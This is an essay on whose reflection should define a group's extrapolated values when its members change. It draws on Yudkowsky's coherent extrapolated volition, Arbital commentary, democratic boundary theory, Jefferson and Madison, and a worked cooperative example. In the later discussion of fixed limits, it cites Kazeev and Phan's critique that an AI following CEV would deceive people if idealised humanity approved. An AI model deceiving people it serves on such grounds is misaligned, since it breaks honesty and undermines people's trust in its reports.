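# Whose reflection defines a collective's values when its members change

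## What it means to extrapolate a collective's values, and why membership matters

A person's extrapolated values are what that person would want if they knew more, had reasoned longer and were more like the person they wish to be. The idea also applies to groups, and it appeals to anyone who wants to act on a group's behalf and suspects that some of the group's present wishes rest on mistakes. But nations, firms, congregations and clubs constantly gain and lose members, and what a group would want on reflection can depend on whose reflection counts.

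Two bodies of writing bear on this. One grew out of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should begin by acting on what humankind would want if it were wiser and better informed. The other is democratic theory, where political philosophers have argued for half a century about who makes up "the people" in rule by the people.

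### From one person's wishes to a group's

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him, because he wanted the diamond. Yudkowsky calls this deeper want Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose if he were better informed.

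Unlike the diamond case, which requires only one extra fact, other cases require a change in the person. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. Full knowledge of Fred's mind would show that he simply hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because Fred would look back on the plan with horror if he became the person he wants to be.

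Yudkowsky uses "distance" for the gap between the real Fred and the extrapolated one, which can be large. If the distance is short, Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it, but if it is long, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. "Spread" and "muddle" describe how definite the answer is. Spread is the degree to which Fred's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and muddle is the degree to which they contradict one another.

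Yudkowsky extends the procedure from Fred to a group by extrapolating each member separately, using a detailed model of that person's mind. In principle, this approximates what would happen if a person were given new knowledge, made to sit and think for a year, and asked for their opinions after fifty years of growing up. The next step is to find agreement among the results. Coherence, in his sense, is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and there is no strong disagreement. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is his proposal that an advanced AI should first act on the wishes that cohere across humanity.

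Coherence is therefore different from a majority. Yudkowsky's own illustration is that a mild, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might fail against a strong, unmuddled one among 10%. He also wanted to require less agreement for ruling something out than for steering people towards one particular future. (He had second thoughts about building such rules into the starting procedure before he finished the essay, fearing that they would make it too hard to replace that procedure with a better one.)

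Extrapolation should shrink some disagreements, because they come from factual errors or from impulses that people would rather not have. Others will remain. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of pizza toppings. On reflection, nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by a runaway machine, but people would still prefer different toppings. The AI should act on the shared wish and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. If nothing coheres, Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense, and he warns against forcing an answer.

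Part of Yudkowsky's definition is that the wishes to be extrapolated are those people would have if they "had grown up farther together". He does not want to extrapolate what each person would become after deciding everything alone, because people shape one another's views by arguing and living together. Changing a collective's members therefore changes not only whose wishes are counted but also whom each member reflects with.

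### Who makes up the people

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose values are extrapolated, or the institution, if an institution can have values of its own. Yudkowsky's base is humanity's billions "as they exist today", and he lets their extrapolated majority decide later whether to include others, such as chimpanzees. A comment on the Arbital page imagines a disagreement over whom to include and how much weight each should get. Alice would give equal weight to every living person, while Dennis would include every human who has ever lived. Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for future generations. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence, so even giving each person an equal vote needs to be justified.

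Democratic theorists call a dispute closely related to this one the boundary problem. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, describes it as the question of who should be entitled to take part in which democratic decision. Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that this was "a problem almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers" who wrote about democracy. Frederick Whelan named the problem in 1983 and was pessimistic about it. He argued that democracy is a way for an existing group to make decisions, so it cannot determine who belongs to the group, because a vote on who may vote would first require deciding who could vote in it.

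This problem arises in real disputes. Arrhenius's *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* discusses the Northern Ireland conflict, where a unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be committed democrats who want a referendum and still disagree about who should vote in it. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and in the Republic of Ireland, while the government in London represented the people of Great Britain. Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Only residents of the city could vote, and many people thought suburban commuters should have been able to vote too.

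Two principles dominate attempts at a solution. Under the all-affected principle, those whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it. Under the all-subjected principle, those subject to a law or rule should have a say in making it.

The two principles can easily give different answers about who should have a say. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), Arrhenius notes that Swedish law on the upkeep of nuclear plants does not bind the Danes, although one of the plants stands just across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes have a claim to influence only if what matters is being affected by the law rather than being subject to it. Andrić points out that tourists are a puzzle for both principles, because a country's laws bind and affect them during a visit, yet hardly anyone thinks that a visitor who happens to be there on election day should vote.

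Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, disputes Whelan's pessimism, arguing that democracy is more than a procedure because it rests on values, above all political equality. Those values can guide the choice of members even where a vote cannot. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) is more sceptical of general principles and argues that the right decision-makers depend on what a practice is for and on local circumstances. A university department hiring a lecturer, for example, might reasonably use a vote of all its staff or a small committee with outside experts. If that is right, a nation and a housing association need not draw their boundaries in the same way.

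The boundary problem still differs somewhat from the choice of an extrapolation base. A voter has to be alive, present and competent. Arrhenius treats future generations as a separate boundary problem because policies will affect them but they are not around to take part, and at most someone could represent them. Extrapolation loosens this requirement because it works from a model of each member instead of their participation, and in principle someone could model a person who is absent, very young or not yet born. Such a model may not be any good, but absence alone no longer excludes a person, so the range of possible members is much wider than in an ordinary election.

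### A cooperative with changing members

Turnover is the replacement of a group's members through birth, death, entry and exit. A small invented example shows how it affects a collective's extrapolated values.

A cooperative owns some land and has 100 founding members. On reflection, 60 of them would conserve the land and 40 would develop it. Each year three of the founding conservers and two of the founding developers leave, and five newcomers take their places. On reflection, 70% of the newcomers would develop the land. Newcomers never leave, and nobody's reflective view changes.

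After ten years, 50 of the 100 founders have gone, 30 of them conservers and 20 developers. The remaining founders split 30 to 20 for conserving, and the 50 newcomers split 35 to 15 for developing. The current members therefore favour developing by 55 to 45. If everyone who belonged at any time in the decade is counted, the split is even, at 75 to 75.

| Whose reflection counts | Conserve | Develop |
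|---|---|---|
| The 100 founding members | 60 | 40 |
| The 100 members after ten years | 45 | 55 |
| All 150 people who belonged during the decade | 75 | 75 |

Someone who set the members aside and read only the cooperative's charter might come away with an answer that matches none of these counts.

Counting the people on each side is a simplification. By Yudkowsky's standard, a group split 60 to 40 may have no coherent wish about the land, and a small camp with strong, settled views could block a larger one that hardly cares. But a simple count makes the cause of every change in the result visible, and it helps to separate three questions that people easily confuse.

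One question is who belongs in the extrapolation base. The table rests on the assumption that only members do. Under the all-affected principle, neighbours who never joined but would lose their water or their view might have a claim. Under the all-subjected principle, the base would consist of the people bound by the cooperative's rules, which could include a tenant on the land and leave out the neighbours.

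Another is the date at which the base closes. Two people can agree that members and nobody else should count, and still disagree about this. After *t* years, for as long as founders remain to be replaced, the expected number of current members who would conserve is

60 − 1.5*t*,

because each year takes away 3 conservers and brings in 1.5 on average. The conservers still lead by 51 to 49 after six years, and they lose their majority during the seventh. By year twenty the last founder has left and the split is 30 to 70. "Count the current members" sounds like a complete rule, but it gives a different result in each of these years, and someone who wanted a particular result could get it by choosing when to ask.

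A group's values can change because its members develop their views or because its membership changes. In a second cooperative, the 100 members never leave. They too start at 60 to 40 for conserving. Over ten years of study and argument, 15 conservers change their minds, and the vote ends at 45 to 55, exactly as in the first cooperative. A good enough extrapolation of the second cooperative's founders, made on the first day, would have given 45 to 55, since those same people reach the later view by learning and thinking. No extrapolation of the first cooperative's founders would give that result, because none of them changed their mind and the whole shift came from the newcomers.

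Most real groups change both because existing members grow and because new members replace old ones. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. The abolitionists among them might be glad that slavery had ended, but he expects that most would recoil from marriage between black and white people, and he asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Part of the change over those two centuries looks like moral learning, passed on and improved from one generation to the next, but everyone alive in 1800 had also died long before 2000. Yudkowsky hopes that key decisions about the future will rest with people now alive, "creating and becoming the minds who rethink", a phrase that covers both the growth of existing members and the addition of new ones.

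### Four views of whose values count

There are four main views about whose values the extrapolation should start from. The simplest is that it should start from the values of today's members and count anyone else only as far as those members would, on reflection, want. The second is that it must also include the values of future members, whose weight should not depend on the goodwill of present ones. The third is that the values belong to the cooperative, firm or nation itself, as expressed in its charter, offices and settled purposes, and can stay the same while every member changes. The fourth is that any starting membership is provisional. The group reflects, revises its list of members accordingly, and then reflects again with the revised membership.

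## The view that today's members are the right starting point

The first of these views starts with today's members and relies on their considered goodwill towards the dead, the unborn and outsiders. Someone can hold it without thinking that present people matter more than anyone else. Its defenders justify this starting point partly by fairness and partly by the need to avoid a fight.

### The case for existing humans

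The fullest defence is in Arbital's article on CEV, which Yudkowsky and others last revised in 2023. The article addresses the common question of why CEV should start from all existing humans rather than from every human who has ever lived, all mammals, or every intelligent being in the universe. It also considers why, if leaving out mammals is acceptable, CEV should not leave out everyone except the people who build the AI. An answer to the first question fails if it also justifies this narrower base, and the article holds its own arguments to that test.

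One argument for this view concerns whether to include mammals in the extrapolation base. A person who wants animals included might be wrong about how much they matter. If that person is right, and nearly everyone would agree after enough thought, the extrapolated humans will choose to bring the animals in, provided that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can rewrite its own rules. If that person is wrong, including animals from the start may make the mistake permanent, presumably because the animals would by then have a say in the matter. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly in 2004 when he explained why he would not begin by giving each individual a separate wish. He thought humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but could not move back.

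The editors also distinguish caring about a creature's welfare from giving its extrapolated values a share of control. Nobody knows what an animal would want if it knew far more and thought far better. The editors imagine extrapolated animals outvoting the humans and choosing to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals, in which case a person who loves animals might regret having given them the vote.

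The editors admit that both arguments would also justify the AI's builders in extrapolating only their own wishes. The builders could say that including the rest of humanity might be wrong, and that if it were right, extrapolating their own wishes would lead to it anyway. They could also say that they care about other people's welfare but fear what other people's extrapolated values contain.

The main argument for this view is therefore about fairness between people who disagree. Some people care a great deal about animals and others hardly at all. If every living person gets an equal share of influence, those who care can use some of theirs to protect animals. Putting animals in the base from the start would give that side extra influence, and the editors see no reason why programmers should favour it. They also expect animals to do well anyway, because few people would gain much from hurting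 them in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be enough to prevent it.

The editors care about fairness between disagreeing people because those people could otherwise fight. Living people can support a project, tolerate it or try to stop it, while the dead and animals cannot. The editors also argue that "everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out.

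In 2004, Yudkowsky tried to show that even bitter enemies might settle on this starting point. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew doing the same job. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, but they could usefully ask him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate the whole world's wishes along with his own. Consistency then requires them to take the same advice.

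He also has a reason for starting with the living that doesn't depend on anyone's power to obstruct. Future people may number in the trillions, but the living "carry the seed complexity", in his phrase. Whatever later people value will have to develop from minds that exist now.

### The dead, the young and the builders

Dead people are harder to exclude than animals. Some contributed to the work (the editors name I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote in the 1960s about machines cleverer than humans), and their extrapolated values would be far less alien than an animal's. The remaining argument for excluding them is the one about agreement. If a large majority of the living would on reflection think it fair to include the physicist Leo Szilard, they can include him, and if they don't, he "won't rise from the grave" to rebuke them.

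Very young children, uncontacted tribes and cryonics patients (people frozen at death in the hope of revival) can't obstruct anything either, but Arbital's editors still include them. They think ignoring powerless living people is much worse than ignoring powerless dead ones. They add that these people will be present in the future that the decision shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that exceptions would complicate a simple boundary. Two of these reasons also apply to people who will be born next year, though the editors don't extend them that far. Those people will also be present in that future, and their parents may take offence too.

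Infants pose another problem, which Yudkowsky had already noticed. A six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an ordinary adult, and extrapolating from that mind alone might produce what he calls a super-infant. The idea that infants should grow into adults comes from their genes and their parents. Other people's ideas of growing up would therefore largely determine an infant's extrapolated wishes, so membership gives infants less control than it gives anyone else.

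As for the builders, Yudkowsky held in 2004 that they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Arbital's editors do give them a veto, to guard against what they call the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of humanity, even after full reflection, would accept a world in which people could own and hurt artificial minds, so long as they themselves were among the owners. The editors propose a check in stages:

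1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, ignoring any concern they might have about the check itself.
2. It then extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and lets them accept or reject the first result. They cannot amend it. They have to judge whether it is too horrible to allow, without asking whether a refusal would get them something better.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but discards every extrapolated decision process that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power.
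4. The contributors vote on this second result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely and people rethink.

The editors see poetic justice in the third stage, because anyone who thinks the powerful may ignore everybody else can hardly complain when the powerful ignore them. But the need for the check is a major concession that a living majority might harm beings outside the base, and that only a small group of the living who happen to care can stop it. If the contributors were also indifferent to artificial minds, the result would still pass the check.

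### Jefferson, Madison and the living majority

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued over a similar starting point. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789 about public debt and constitutions, Jefferson took it as self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the living may use it and enjoy what it yields but don't own it outright. He wrote that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it.

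He reasoned from the individual to the group. A man's claim to his land ends when he dies, and the next holder has it under the rules of the remaining society. A society's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, so a generation's claims also end when it dies. On this premise, the nation is not a separate entity whose will could outlast its members.

Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die 34 years later. Real populations change every day, so he then asked how long it takes for most of the adults alive at a given moment to die. He used a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. A society with 23,994 births a year and deaths at the ages in Buffon's table would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded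 to 19 years.

The length of that term depends on who is counted. By the same table, half of people of all ages would be dead after 24 years and 8 months. Since the population stays constant, people born since the start would then begin to outnumber those who were alive at the start. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, calls this moment the demographic turning point.

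Whether the base includes all living people or only adults matters for CEV, because Arbital's base includes small children. After 19 years, half of the adults in Buffon's society would be new, but if nobody immigrates, all of them were at least two years old at the start. A base of all living people would therefore remain a majority of adults for about six years longer than a base of living adults. It would last longer still where people live longer, but it would lose its majority within a generation.

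Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of 4 February 1790, agreed with much of this but doubted that the living are so independent of the dead. He argued that nature gives the living a title to the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe a debt that they can settle only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. If the founders of the cooperative had drained its land, this argument would let them keep some say over the drained fields. Arbital's editors admit that dead people contributed to the work, but reply that the dead can't protest. That is a good reply to someone worried about conflict, but it would not have satisfied Madison, who saw the debt as a matter of equity.

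Madison also questioned the step from living individuals to a living majority. He held that a majority's authority over a minority comes from an agreement rather than from nature, and that in strict theory every member has to assent to it. People who come of age later have not assented, so either everyone must agree again whenever a new member arrives, or silence has to count as assent. Madison chose the second. The same difficulty arises for an extrapolation, because the wishes of the living give no single answer until someone has decided how to combine them, and the living did not make that decision together. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must choose the first rule, though he hopes that humanity would later replace it.

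Madison had doubts about Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living, but he wanted to see it announced in America as "a salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from imposing unjust burdens on its successors. He was right that the principle limits the living. If the earth belongs to them, the people of 1789 have no more authority over the people of 1820 than the dead have over the people of 1789. The principle therefore supports a base that moves as the population changes, and it is hard to use in defence of closing the base on one date and letting the result shape everything afterwards.

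### Would the living repair an omission?

The argument that omissions are repairable holds only if the living would, on reflection, want to repair them. In 2004, Yudkowsky described a case in which they might not. Suppose that only 20% of people care about niceness, even after extrapolation. The rest might agree that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Among the voters, only the 20% who care about fairness would lose anything under this rule. He called this "a real possibility". He still opposed writing in a prohibition, because he thought that programmers who fix the outcome in advance take the decision away from humanity. He would let them switch the process off before it becomes irrevocable, but not steer it.

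Jefferson considered a similar reassurance, that people who can repeal an old law are as free as if it had expired. He answered that the power to repeal is not equivalent, because factions, bribery and unequal representation get in the way, though he allowed that it might be if the majority's will could always be obtained fairly. A perfect extrapolation would come close to meeting that condition, since bribery and factions would not distort its account of what people want. But people who can repeal a law act for themselves, while an excluded animal or artificial mind has to rely on others wanting to include it, and most people may not care even if the extrapolation is perfect.

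Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings. Few people would accept a plan to extrapolate only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, or only those of men, even if its defenders said that the chief executive, or men in general, would on reflection want to treat everyone well. That might be true, but there is a real chance that it is false, and those left out would then suffer. Animals and possible digital minds face the same risk if only humans' wishes are extrapolated. Moret thinks their odds are worse, because people tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and factory farming shows how much suffering people will inflict for slightly better-tasting food.

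Arbital's editors treated uncertainty about animals as a reason to wait. Moret treats it as a reason to include them, because a real chance that a being can suffer is enough to make harming it wrong, other things equal. Moret also rejects the defence that human goodwill already covers animals. If reflection would protect animals whether or not they are in the base, including them has no downside. If including them would change what the AI does, then leaving them out deprives them of something that human goodwill does not provide.

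The editors' best answer to the dilemma is that inclusion might make things worse, because extrapolated animals could have strange preferences. Moret replies that the victims of any cruel plan would be in the base too, and that the wish to escape extreme suffering is about as strong as a wish can be. This reply works well against the scenario of animal god-emperors, but less well against milder conflicts, in which a huge number of animals might outvote humans over something that hurts nobody very much.

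Moret also finds it inconsistent that the editors include powerless humans out of decency but exclude animals partly because they have no power to protest. If earlier societies had decided whom to include by what seemed acceptable to the powerful, they would have left out many people. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, because extrapolating a single person would be even simpler.

The editors want a rule that people with very different moralities would let stand, and they can say that they never meant to rank beings by moral importance. Moret concedes that where powerful people strongly prefer a human base, a campaign for a wider one could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. There is also a technical risk that an AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then misjudge how much they suffer. Moret claims strong reasons for the wider base but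 leaves open whether anyone should try to build it.

Nor is it certain that a small group of animal-lovers could protect animals in the way that the editors expect. That depends on how the extrapolated people bargain. In a note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital in 2023, he accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one design, in which each participant would have an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks broke down. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that everyone else rates this hell at −100, heaven at +1 and nothing at all at 0. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the value of a breakdown to each person in the 99% is

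0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Everyone else would be slightly better off getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Giving extra power to small groups with strong feelings helps cruel groups as well as kind ones. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from this baseline, but he doesn't name another one.

Someone who fears what the living might choose could also limit what any set of members may authorise. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because it still judges answers by what humanity would want. An AI following CEV would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. They propose that developers train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for law, which no extrapolated wish could override. They argue that achieving almost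 any set of goals requires these things, and that developers can check for them today without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation.

Yudkowsky's complaint about fixed rights also applies here. He expected that if he wrote down ten of them, he would get at least three wrong. Kazeev and Phan reply to critics of their limits that accuracy and competence are judged by facts and outcomes rather than by anyone's preferences, though they grant that their defence of the limits comes from a particular tradition. Such limits are attractive when choosing members because they hold whoever is in the base. But they would protect outsiders only a little, because an AI could be accurate, honest and lawful while serving people who ignore animals and successors, provided that the law lets them.

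### Is "everyone now alive" an obvious line?

The argument from agreement works only if people would in fact agree to count just the living. The Arbital commenter listed rival weightings, from equal votes for the living to votes for everyone who has ever lived, and doubts that any of them is a strong Schelling point. Bob, another of the commenter's characters, would give equal weight to every creature whose values someone could plausibly extrapolate.

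The commenter also argues that the editors' rule of equal votes works against their aim of preventing conflict. The natural way to prevent conflict is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal votes would instead take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators now have, and these are the people best placed to cause trouble. The commenter thinks a superintelligence would create enough wealth that people who simply want a happy, normal life would not mind. But many people also care how the rest of the world goes, and their wishes will compete for the same resources.

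The case for starting with today's members is weakest where it moves from avoiding a fight to giving everyone an equal vote. The wish to avoid a fight, taken alone, favours weighting people by their power. Justifying equal votes for all the living, including infants and uncontacted tribes, requires an appeal to fairness, and the same appeal can be made for the dead, the unborn and animals. Defenders can still reasonably reply that their choice of whom to count only has to be easier to accept than the alternatives, because counting the living requires no estimate of anyone's influence and no guess about who will exist in a century.

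Starting from today's members requires choosing a date. For humanity as a whole, moving the date by a day changes very little, but in the cooperative the conservers lose their majority during the seventh year, so the choice of year can determine what happens to the land. Yudkowsky tests for self-serving advice about what an AI should do by deleting the adviser's name and looking at what general policy is left. This test rules out a man's advice that the AI should let him own the world. "Now" works rather like a name, since it picks out the adviser's own generation. Without it, the policy is only to extrapolate whoever is alive, at an unspecified time.

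A defender might reply that people always have to act at a particular time, and that later people will get their turn. Rose discusses Ludvig Beckman's version of this argument, that generations cannot rule one another because each is free to keep or change the laws it inherits. Rose answers that people born just after a decision remain a minority until the demographic turning point, and that inherited policy leaves them much less freedom than Beckman supposes. Beckman's argument is stronger where the question comes up regularly, as in a cooperative that consulted its members' reflective wishes every year and so gave each newcomer a turn. The argument doesn't help people who arrive after a single extrapolation with permanent effects, because they would get no turn.

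Moret's proposal would remove the fixed date by having the AI act, at each moment, on the extrapolated wishes of all the beings that exist then. Moret rejects the alternative of satisfying everyone who can be expected to exist after the AI has acted, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those. Under Moret's proposal, present members would have reason to be careful about which beings they create, because those beings' wishes would count from then on. The proposal is close to Jefferson's principle, extended to every sentient creature. Like his, it gives those who don't yet exist no say in earlier decisions, including whether to create them.

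## The view that future members must be counted too

Defenders of this view think that today's members alone are the wrong group to define a collective's values, however well they reflect, because later members will live with the result.

The usual argument for this view is the all-affected principle, which says that a group has no legitimate authority to make a decision unless the people whose interests are at stake have a voice in it, even if the decision happens to treat them well. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, separates this from an argument about justice between generations, in which giving future people a voice is a means to fair shares and should be given up if it doesn't work. The Blog of the APA's *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025) notes that defenders of public bodies for future generations, which Finland and Wales among others have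 tried, often use both arguments.

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö denies that anyone now alive can affect people several generations ahead. Even if that is right, the cooperative's problem remains, because next year's members may already be adults living nearby.

### From actual effects to possible ones

Anyone who applies the all-affected principle has to decide which effects count. Suppose only actual effects do, and the members are deciding whether to build on land when building would deprive their neighbours of water. The neighbours should have taken part if the members build, but had no claim to take part if the members leave the land alone. Nobody can then say who belongs in the decision until it is over, and the outcome may depend on who took part.

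The political philosopher Robert Goodin avoided this circle in 2007 by counting possible effects. The neighbours belong because one of the options would take their water, whichever option wins. But members who were already taking that water could still shut the neighbours out by keeping the issue off the agenda. Goodin therefore includes everyone whose interests will "probably be affected by any possible decision under any possible political agenda", in the definition that Zwarthoed quotes. A group could in principle decide to do almost anything to almost anyone, so this definition covers nearly everybody, including people who will live later.

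The word "probably" leaves some room for a narrower version, and *The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) lists the choice between actual, probable and possible effects among the questions that any full version of the principle must answer. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) points out that philosophers who accept the unlimited version tend to concede at once that nobody could put it into practice. That concession matters less for extrapolation, which doesn't require anyone to vote.

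A more serious difficulty is that an unlimited base no longer belongs to any particular group. If nearly everyone is in both the cooperative's base and the base of the firm next door, the two will have almost the same extrapolated values, and it is hard to say what "the cooperative's values" could mean. This is less of a problem for humanity, because all living people are already in Yudkowsky's base, so Goodin's argument mainly adds future people, and perhaps other kinds of mind.

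In the cooperative, the effect of adding later members depends on how far ahead the base looks. Suppose that on the founding day it includes everyone who will belong at any time in the next *T* years, up to the twentieth. It then contains

60 + 1.5*T* conservers and 40 + 3.5*T* developers.

The two sides tie if the horizon is ten years, and the developers win 110 to 90 if it is twenty. Anyone who counts future members therefore has to choose how far ahead to count, just as anyone who counts only today's members has to choose a date.

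Equal votes may also be the wrong way to count people with unequal stakes. Andreas Bengtson's 2020 thesis, which shares the title *Who Should Decide?* with the 2024 chapter on who should hire a lecturer, discusses a version of the principle that gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake. Suppose that a member's stake is the number of years they will spend in the cooperative while the decision stands. Over *T* years there are 100*T* member-years in all, and if turnover is spread evenly through each year, conservers account for

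60*T* − 0.75*T*²

of them. They keep their majority until the horizon passes about 13 years and 4 months, rather than ten years, because the founders are there from the beginning. Years are only a rough measure, though. How much someone has at stake in a piece of land depends partly on what they value.

This kind of weighting makes little difference in a whole nation, because a person born next century will have a lifetime at stake, just as a person born today does. Zwarthoed notes the worry that future people so outnumber the living that equal votes would give them too much priority. One response is to give future people less weight, which requires a separate justification. Another is to keep the membership unchanged and limit what the living may decide, for instance by giving representatives of future people a veto.

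### Rules that outlast their makers

The all-subjected principle looks more restrained, since most rules affect many more people than they bind. Andrić defends it in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), a collection of papers by several philosophers and political scientists. His starting point is that democracy is a form of self-government, and that a group governs itself only if the people who make a decision are the same individuals as the people it binds. If *A* is the set of people who decide and *B* the set of people bound, then for every person *i*,

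*i* ∈ *A* if and only if *i* ∈ *B*.

Andrić compares the two principles by imagining decisions in one state that matter to the citizens of another. The first state might choose whether to subsidise its metal industry or its timber industry, and its neighbours might gain or lose a great deal of money as a result. It might demolish an old church that the neighbours hold sacred. Most people would still let the first state decide in these cases, which favours the all-subjected principle. But the all-affected principle seems to explain what is wrong when the state declares war on its neighbours or builds factories whose smoke blows over their cities.

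Andrić disputes that explanation. Even if the neighbours had votes on the war, but too few to stop it, the war would be just as wrong, so their lack of a vote cannot be what made it wrong. The same is true of the cooperative. If the founders wanted to poison the soil for a quick profit, letting next year's five newcomers vote and lose would not excuse them. Some duties to later people therefore hold whether or not those people belong to the base.

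Yet Andrić's condition also gives later members a claim, because who is in *B* changes while a rule stays in force. If the 100 founders pass a permanent ban on building, the people who made the ban and the people it binds are the same on the first day. After ten years, half of those it binds had no part in making it, and after twenty years nobody who made it is still a member. If the newcomers can easily repeal the ban, they may count as governing themselves, as in Beckman's point about inherited laws. If the founders had built houses instead, the newcomers could not undo that by repeal.

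Beckman argues in Bowman's collection that the principle covers a cooperative's rules, even though they are not laws in the everyday sense. On his account, law consists of rules of conduct that belong to a system, which must also have rules for making and changing rules and a body that settles what the rules require. Law in this sense requires neither coercion nor a state. Housing associations, sports clubs and firms all meet this standard, and a band of pirates might too.

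Goodin and Arrhenius, also writing in Bowman's collection, criticise the principle by asking when a person is subject to a law. Some laws pick out people at one moment, as when the United States made payments in 2020 to people who had filed a tax return for 2019. Most laws are timeless and apply to anyone who comes within their reach until somebody repeals them. American men must register for possible conscription at 18, so a 17-year-old boy is almost certain to come under that law within a year. It seems odd to deny him a say because he is not yet 18, and odder to hold a new vote on every birthday. But an Australian who runs a betting website might also move to Sweden one day and come under a Swedish ban. Many of today's voters would lose their say if a person had to be subject to a law immediately and for certain, while far more people would gain one if it were enough to be subject to it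 sooner or later, with some likelihood.

Goodin and Arrhenius count this as a failure because supporters of the all-subjected principle often recommend it for staying close to existing electorates. An extrapolation base doesn't need to match an electorate, so the growth is not a problem in itself. Another of their objections does apply to extrapolation. A law on pollution binds the polluters, so the principle gives a say to them and not to the people who drink the water. It would leave out the cooperative's neighbours in the same way.

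The law of nuisance also suggests a reason for leaving out some later members. A person who builds a house beside a factory that already gives off fumes has a weaker complaint than one whose house was there first. Similarly, someone who joins the cooperative knowing that it bans building has a weaker complaint about the ban. This reasoning doesn't apply to people born into a nation, because they never had the chance to stay away.

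Bengtson gives a clearer case of rules imposed on the unborn. In it, a country passes a law requiring everyone born after a certain date to spend a year in the army from their nineteenth birthday. The country already has enough soldiers, but its citizens think that discipline builds character and suspect that future people would choose otherwise. None of the people the law will bind exist when the citizens vote. Bengtson concludes that, on the all-subjected principle, these future people have a claim to take part in the decision, and the law wrongs them twice, by overriding their judgement for their own good and by excluding them from the decision.

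Bengtson nevertheless rejects both principles, because he thinks neither explains why any particular person must be included. One vote among millions gives a person almost no control over their own life, and a group can still control its affairs with one member missing. Andrić replies that a group that leaves out one of the people it governs is at best almost self-governing. Bengtson's objection also has less force for later members, because the people left out of the decision will eventually make up the entire group.

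### The dead and their projects

If people who don't exist yet can have a claim, people who no longer exist might have one too. Bengtson argues that the all-affected principle implies this if events after a person's death can harm that person, as many philosophers think. His example is Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after he died, so a change in patent law would alter his legal position. The example is strained, since the patents matter mainly to whoever owns them now.

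A better example for the cooperative is a founder who spent thirty years planting a wood before she joined and died hoping that it would stand. If her interests include the success of what she worked for, felling the wood sets them back, and she must be counted under the all-affected principle. But if an interest has to make a difference to somebody's experience, she has none left. Even if she does still have interests, her claim seems to cover only the wood and not the whole estate, which is much less than a full vote for every dead founder. Madison similarly tied the debt owed to the dead to the improvements they had made.

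The dead have an advantage over the unborn because they had values and could state them. Bengtson suggests that people could leave voting instructions in their wills for a trustee to carry out, or that a third of a legislature could have the power to delay bills that seriously conflict with dead people's interests. The advantage is even greater when extrapolating values, because the founder may have left letters, records and friends who knew her mind, while someone who will join in fifty years has left no such evidence.

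The all-subjected principle gives her no claim, because no rule binds her anymore.

| Principle | Later members | Dead founders | Neighbours who may lose water | Tenant on the land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected, actual effects | If the result changes their lives | If it damages their projects and that counts as harm | Only if the members build | If it changes the tenancy |
| All-affected, possible effects | Yes | Yes, if their projects count as interests | Yes, with nearly everyone else | Yes |
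| All-subjected | If the rule lasts until they join | No | No | If the rules bind the tenant |

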